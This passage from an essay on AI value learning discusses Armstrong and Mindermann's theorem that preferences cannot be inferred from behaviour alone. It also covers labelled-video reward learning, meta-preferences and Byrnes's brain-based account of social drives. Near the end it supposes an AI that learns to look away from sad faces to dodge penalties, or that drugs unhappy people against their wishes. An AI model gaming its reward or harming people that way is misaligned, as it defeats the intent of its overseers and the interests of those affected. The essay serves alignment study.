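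But five years before he made this claim on AXRP, Armstrong helped prove a theorem that seems to rule it out. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that what someone values can't be inferred from their behaviour, even by favouring simple explanations, unless they are known to be rational.

### Wanting, dreading and habit

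Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring a reward function from behaviour. Researchers usually assume that people do what is best by their own standards, apart from random slips. On that assumption, someone who loses nearly every game of chess must want to lose.

To allow for systematic mistakes, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with two functions. The reward function R scores what the person does in each situation. The planner p contains the person's reasoning and biases, and it turns any reward function into a policy. A planner and a reward explain someone with policy π if

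p(R) = π

The AI can observe π but not p or R. To make its task easier, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that it knows π perfectly, so it can predict what the person would do in every situation.

Suppose that every evening Maria can either phone a friend or watch television, and she always phones. At least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | Reward for phoning | Reward for television | Planner |
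|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, reward R | 1 | 0 | Picks the higher reward |
| Anti-rational, reward −R | −1 | 0 | Picks the lower reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Phones whatever the rewards are |

Watching Maria for another year won't show which of the three explanations is right, because they all predict the same calls. But what an AI acting on her behalf should do depends on which one is right. It should help her make more calls if she is rational and disconnect her phone if she is anti-rational. If she is indifferent, it has no reason to do either.

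The same trick works for any number of situations. Whatever somebody does, a rational agent would do the same if its reward function gave 1 for exactly those actions and 0 for everything else. Every other reward function is compatible with the behaviour too, because some planner will always produce that behaviour from it, even if only by ignoring the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result showing that, whatever the AI does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. The AI can't rule out that reward function from the behaviour alone.

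### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Any set of data fits many theories, and scientists usually deal with this by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest program that produces something. Applying a planner to a reward function takes only a short piece of code, so any pair that explains the behaviour gives us a program for the behaviour that is hardly longer:

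K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c

where c is a small constant. The indifferent explanation, which we can write as (p_π, 0), needs only a program for the behaviour and a reward of zero:

K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(π) + c

Together, these mean that no explanation can be much simpler than saying that the agent is indifferent, that it is perfectly rational about doing exactly what it does, or that it is the anti-rational counterpart of that rational agent.

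A believable account of a person probably has to be longer, because it also has to record which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. The account would have to include such differences. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim about length only as a conjecture, since "believable" has no formal definition.

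But even if the conjecture is false, simplicity can't tell what someone wants from what they dread. Take any believable pair (p, R), and define a reversed planner −p by the rule −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

so the reversed planner with the reversed reward produces the same behaviour. Adding two minus signs makes the program only slightly longer. If both reward functions ended up on an AI's list of candidates, they would have no compromise to offer, however quickly the returns on each diminished.

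Someone could invent a programming language in which the true explanation is the shortest, but they would have to know the true explanation first. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and compare their result to David Hume's argument that statements about what ought to be don't follow from statements about what is. The theorem means that an AI needs some assumption about people before it can infer their values, not that those values are unknowable. Whether Armstrong's claim holds depends on how much psychology that assumption has to contain.

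### Labels as an assumption

Concept extrapolation avoids the theorem in one respect, because it starts from videos that someone has labelled rather than from behaviour alone. The AI treats a high reward as evidence that the video shows something good, which determines whether the reward function needs a minus sign. If Maria labels videos of her phone calls "happy", the AI will not conclude that it should disconnect her phone.

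However, labelling videos is also behaviour. The same labels could come from a person who marks what she values, from one who marks what she dreads, or from one who presses the left-hand button whenever a video shows a smile. Developers who take the labels at face value are choosing the first explanation. That choice is a normative assumption, although a very short and reasonable one.

The labelled videos fit both R1 (make people happy) and R2 (make videos of happy people), so the developers need another reason to prefer one. In CoinRun, one person supplied that reason by choosing between two pictures. The developers also need a way to extend R1 to people whose lives are unlike any in the videos.

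A language model also needs assumptions about human psychology, even though it learns from billions of sentences in which people explain what they want and regret. What people say and write is part of their policy, which the theorem assumes the AI already knows in full. An AI could predict every word Maria would say about her friends and still need to assume that she means it. This assumption is again short and reasonable for most of what people say, but it is less reasonable when they flatter, boast or deceive themselves.

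### Looking inside Alice

Behaviour is not enough, as in the theorem about eliciting latent knowledge, so we might look inside the person instead. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which Bob can beat only if he holds one particular pair of cards, but he has been playing very confidently. She must either call (stay in and compare hands) or fold (give up the money), and she calls.

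Perhaps Alice wants the money and has worked out that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and infers from his confidence that he has the stronger hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, and both lead her to call.

If Alice were a program, we could read her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 0.5. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 0.5. It seems we could infer what she wants from the code, but only if the variable called "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this is the symbol grounding problem again, and that a human Alice's symbols would be in her brain, where they aren't labelled.

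Armstrong's post *Learning human preferences* turns this into three kinds of knowledge:

- Black-box knowledge is knowing what an agent does in every situation. For Alice, it includes the fact that she calls.
- White-box knowledge is knowing the algorithm inside. It resembles having Alice's code with every name replaced by a random string.
- Structured white-box knowledge also includes what the parts mean, so that we know which part contains her beliefs and which her preferences.

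Simplicity is a good guide for getting from the first kind to the second, because the simplest algorithm that fits the behaviour is often a useful model of it. It fails for getting from the second to the third, because nothing in the code prevents us from attaching the label "preferences", or any other label, to the part that stores beliefs. We could also call almost the whole program the "action selector" and leave the preferences empty. This is the indifferent agent again, and it is simpler than a sensible division because nobody has to specify the boundaries between the parts.

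Armstrong's remedy is to add enough assumptions that only something very like a preference can fit the label. For instance, preferences change more slowly than beliefs, sudden changes in them tend to accompany a personal crisis, and a red face and shouting mean anger. He says that people have to supply these assumptions explicitly, because observation can provide at most white-box knowledge. This is quite a concession, because the list looks like the beginning of a theory of psychology. In his optimistic scenario, a few assumptions are enough for an algorithm to work out how people understand one another and then find their preferences. In his pessimistic one, preferences, beliefs and biases are so entangled that even a long list isn't enough.

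One reader of the post was more optimistic, arguing that an AI that tries to predict people should find the idea of a preference as useful as we do. The reader gave the example of a hockey match in which the teams switch ends at the start of the second period. Anyone who knows that each team wants to score can describe the change very briefly, but a description that leaves out what the teams want would have to explain why all the players had started skating the other way. Armstrong replied that an AI might find the idea useful, but that what is simple for us, with our built-in understanding of other minds, may not be simple for an AI, so somebody should test it.

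The hockey example is good evidence that a capable AI will represent what people are trying to achieve. But it doesn't overturn the theorem, because the indifferent planner may contain the same efficient program, including the part that steers each team towards the right goal. The theorem is about the further step of treating that part as what the players value, and a better world-model isn't enough to justify that step.

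### Preferences about preferences

People have conflicting preferences, so even an AI that had found all of someone's preferences would need a way to combine them. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting cigarettes. Armstrong hopes to use preferences about preferences, which he calls meta-preferences, to settle conflicts among a person's other preferences.

An early version of Armstrong's research programme turned this into a procedure. According to *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, it starts with "partial preferences", simple judgements that A is better than B, each tied to the mental model the person was using at the time. The AI sorts them by level and combines them from the top down, revising the procedure after each level. For the smoker, it would apply the wish to be free of the craving before deciding how much the craving counted. On AXRP,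 Armstrong also mentioned the opposite order, extrapolating the ordinary preferences first and then fitting them to the meta-preferences. He didn't know which order would work better.

The advantage of using meta-preferences is that the standard comes from the people concerned rather than from a psychologist's idea of a healthy mind. But the AI has to infer meta-preferences from behaviour too. A smoker who says he wants to quit may mean it, or he may be saying it because his doctor is listening. Even his view of his own values may depend on the order of the questions, as Armstrong and Mindermann note.

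Meta-preferences are not always the better guide either. A gay man whose parents taught him that his feelings were sinful may wish he didn't have them, and many people would not want an AI to put that wish first. The rule that meta-preferences override other preferences is therefore another normative assumption. Armstrong accepts that there is no "true essence of human value" for the procedure to discover. He concludes that no theory guarantees success or failure, and he regards the question as more experimental than theoretical.

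### A model of how feelings show

A reader of Armstrong's post about the happy videos thought the AI needed more psychology than Armstrong allowed. In the reader's view, the AI should treat a smile as evidence of a good state of mind, not as good in itself. To do this, it needs a generative model of how hidden causes (feelings) produce observations (faces), and a reward that depends on the hidden causes.

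Suppose half the people in some videos are happy, and that happy people smile 80% of the time and unhappy people 20%. By Bayes' rule,

P(happy | smile) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

Now suppose the AI learns that one of them is an actor in a cheerful role, who smiles 95% of the time whatever he feels. His smile is no longer evidence, so the probability that he is happy returns to 0.5. An AI that valued smiles themselves would score him the same as anyone else who smiled.

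A generative model would also improve R1's fit to the labels. In the earlier calculation, R1 fit them much worse than R2 did because it treated ten misleading faces as random errors. An AI that understood acting, and knew that the labellers had only watched the videos, could predict which ten they would get wrong. R1 would then fit the labels about as well as R2. In terms of planners and rewards, the AI would explain the labels as coming from people who care about happiness and make predictable mistakes in judging it.

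The labels would still fit people who care only about faces and make no mistakes. The reader therefore wanted the AI to favour explanations in which other people's mental states matter. R2 doesn't need mental states, since the video files alone explain the labels. Designers would have to build in this preference as a normative assumption, but the model of how people show their feelings could come from data. The reader doubted that ordinary neural networks would learn such a model, because they map observations straight to outputs. That seems too pessimistic, since networks trained only to predict moves in a board game have learned to represent the position on the board.

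### How people come to care about each other

People show that a mind can learn a world-model and come to care about some of the things it represents. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has spent years trying to explain how this happens. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and builds concepts from experience, and a steering subsystem in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes specify the circuits of the steering subsystem, which supplies the brain's reward function, including hunger, pain and social drives.

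*Symbol grounding & human social instincts* explains why social drives are puzzling. Suppose Rita makes a remark about politics that implies you are stupid. You understand it through a pattern of activity in the cortex, made up of concepts you have learned. The genes can't specify in advance which neurons will represent Rita or her opinion of you, yet the pattern has to set off an innate reaction.

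Goslings may solve a simpler version of the problem. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, they become attached to something they see, usually their mother, and then follow it. Byrnes suggests that a crude innate detector responds to anything roughly mother-like, and that a learning circuit uses this signal to learn the object's detailed appearance. The circuit then permanently stops learning. This is much like training on labelled examples, and it has the same weakness, because goslings have become attached to boots and boxes. Byrnes says that he hasn't read enough of the research to know whether the explanation is right.

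Other people's feelings are harder, because no simple detector can see them. Byrnes's main account, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, proposes that the brain borrows its knowledge of its own feelings:

1. Innate detectors respond to faces, voices and ways of walking, and signal that another person is present.
2. A learning circuit comes to predict this signal, so that merely thinking about someone can also produce it.
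3. The signal draws attention away from the sensations of one's own body for a fraction of a second.
4. Another circuit has learned from one's own experience to link the concept of stress with bodily arousal. If you are thinking about your boss, Zoe, and she seems stressed, the circuit now responds to her stress.

The steering subsystem thus gets information about Zoe's feelings in terms it can use, without having any concept of a boss or a deadline. Whether this information leads to concern depends on a separate setting in Byrnes's model, which marks Zoe as a friend or an enemy. Her distress feels bad if she is a friend and good if she is an enemy. The same understanding of her feelings can therefore lead to compassion or spite, much as the same behaviour is compatible with both R and −R.

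In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes concludes that without the steering subsystem, the cortex could model how things are but would have no basis for how they ought to be. He expects that future AI built on similar principles will have a place in its code for a reward function, and that with the wrong one it will be callously indifferent to people. He doesn't know what the right one is. He takes little comfort from the relatively good behaviour of language models, because he attributes it to their imitation of human text.

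His explanation of why the reward function itself has to generalise applies directly to training on videos. In *Social drives 1*, he imagines an animal whose reward function punishes it only when it can see a spider. The animal would soon learn to avoid the punishment by closing its eyes. People stay afraid with their eyes closed because learning circuits also send the fear signal when a person merely believes that a spider is near. Similarly, an AI penalised only for the sad faces it can see might learn to look away, even if its world-model still represented the sad people.

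People do look away from suffering. Byrnes also mentions our concern for teddy bears and our ability to stop seeing an enemy as a person. He notes that sympathy alone would push us to slip antidepressants into unhappy people's drinks against their wishes, and thinks a separate drive for other people's approval is what usually stops us. So an AI that copied only the human response to happiness could do things most people would find appalling.

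Byrnes regards the basic division of the brain and the first two steps as secure, feels fairly good about the next two, and calls the specific drives speculative. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls his work a "remarkable synthesis" of the research. Byrnes acknowledges, however, that most evolutionary psychologists would reject his premise that the cortex learns from scratch. The most recent version of his paper, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), still presents the theory as a sketch, and in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* he says it needs much more work, especially data on the brain's wiring.

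Developers have an advantage over evolution in that they already understand the concepts they want the AI to learn. They can label a million examples of happiness, while the genes have only crude detectors. But labeling examples once may not be enough. A reader of Byrnes's series pointed out that an AI's concepts keep changing as it learns, so whatever connects them to its reward function has to change too. A circuit that stopped learning, like the gosling's, would gradually get worse at detecting its target.

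### Supplied psychology and learned psychology

"A theory of human psychology" can mean an explicit account that designers write into the AI, or knowledge of people that the AI learns from data. Armstrong claims only that the explicit account is unnecessary. His proposal still depends heavily on learned knowledge, which must be good enough for the AI to tell a contented man with a gloomy face from a miserable actor, and to predict when the people who label the videos will confuse them.

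This would spare the designers from working out how hormones, faces and memories are related, and there is little reason to think they could do it better than a system that learns from large amounts of data. On Byrnes's account, genes don't define happiness, so his work doesn't show that designers must define it. He wants designers to understand how a learned concept acquires value, and a theory of that is about the AI's own motivation as much as about people.

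Designers still have to decide whose judgements to trust, whether feelings count for more than appearances, and which preferences to favour when a person's preferences conflict. They can state these decisions briefly, without explaining how a mind works, but they can't derive them from any number of videos, or even from a complete theory of psychology. Similarly, measurement could not have settled which part of honour Homer's AI should increase.
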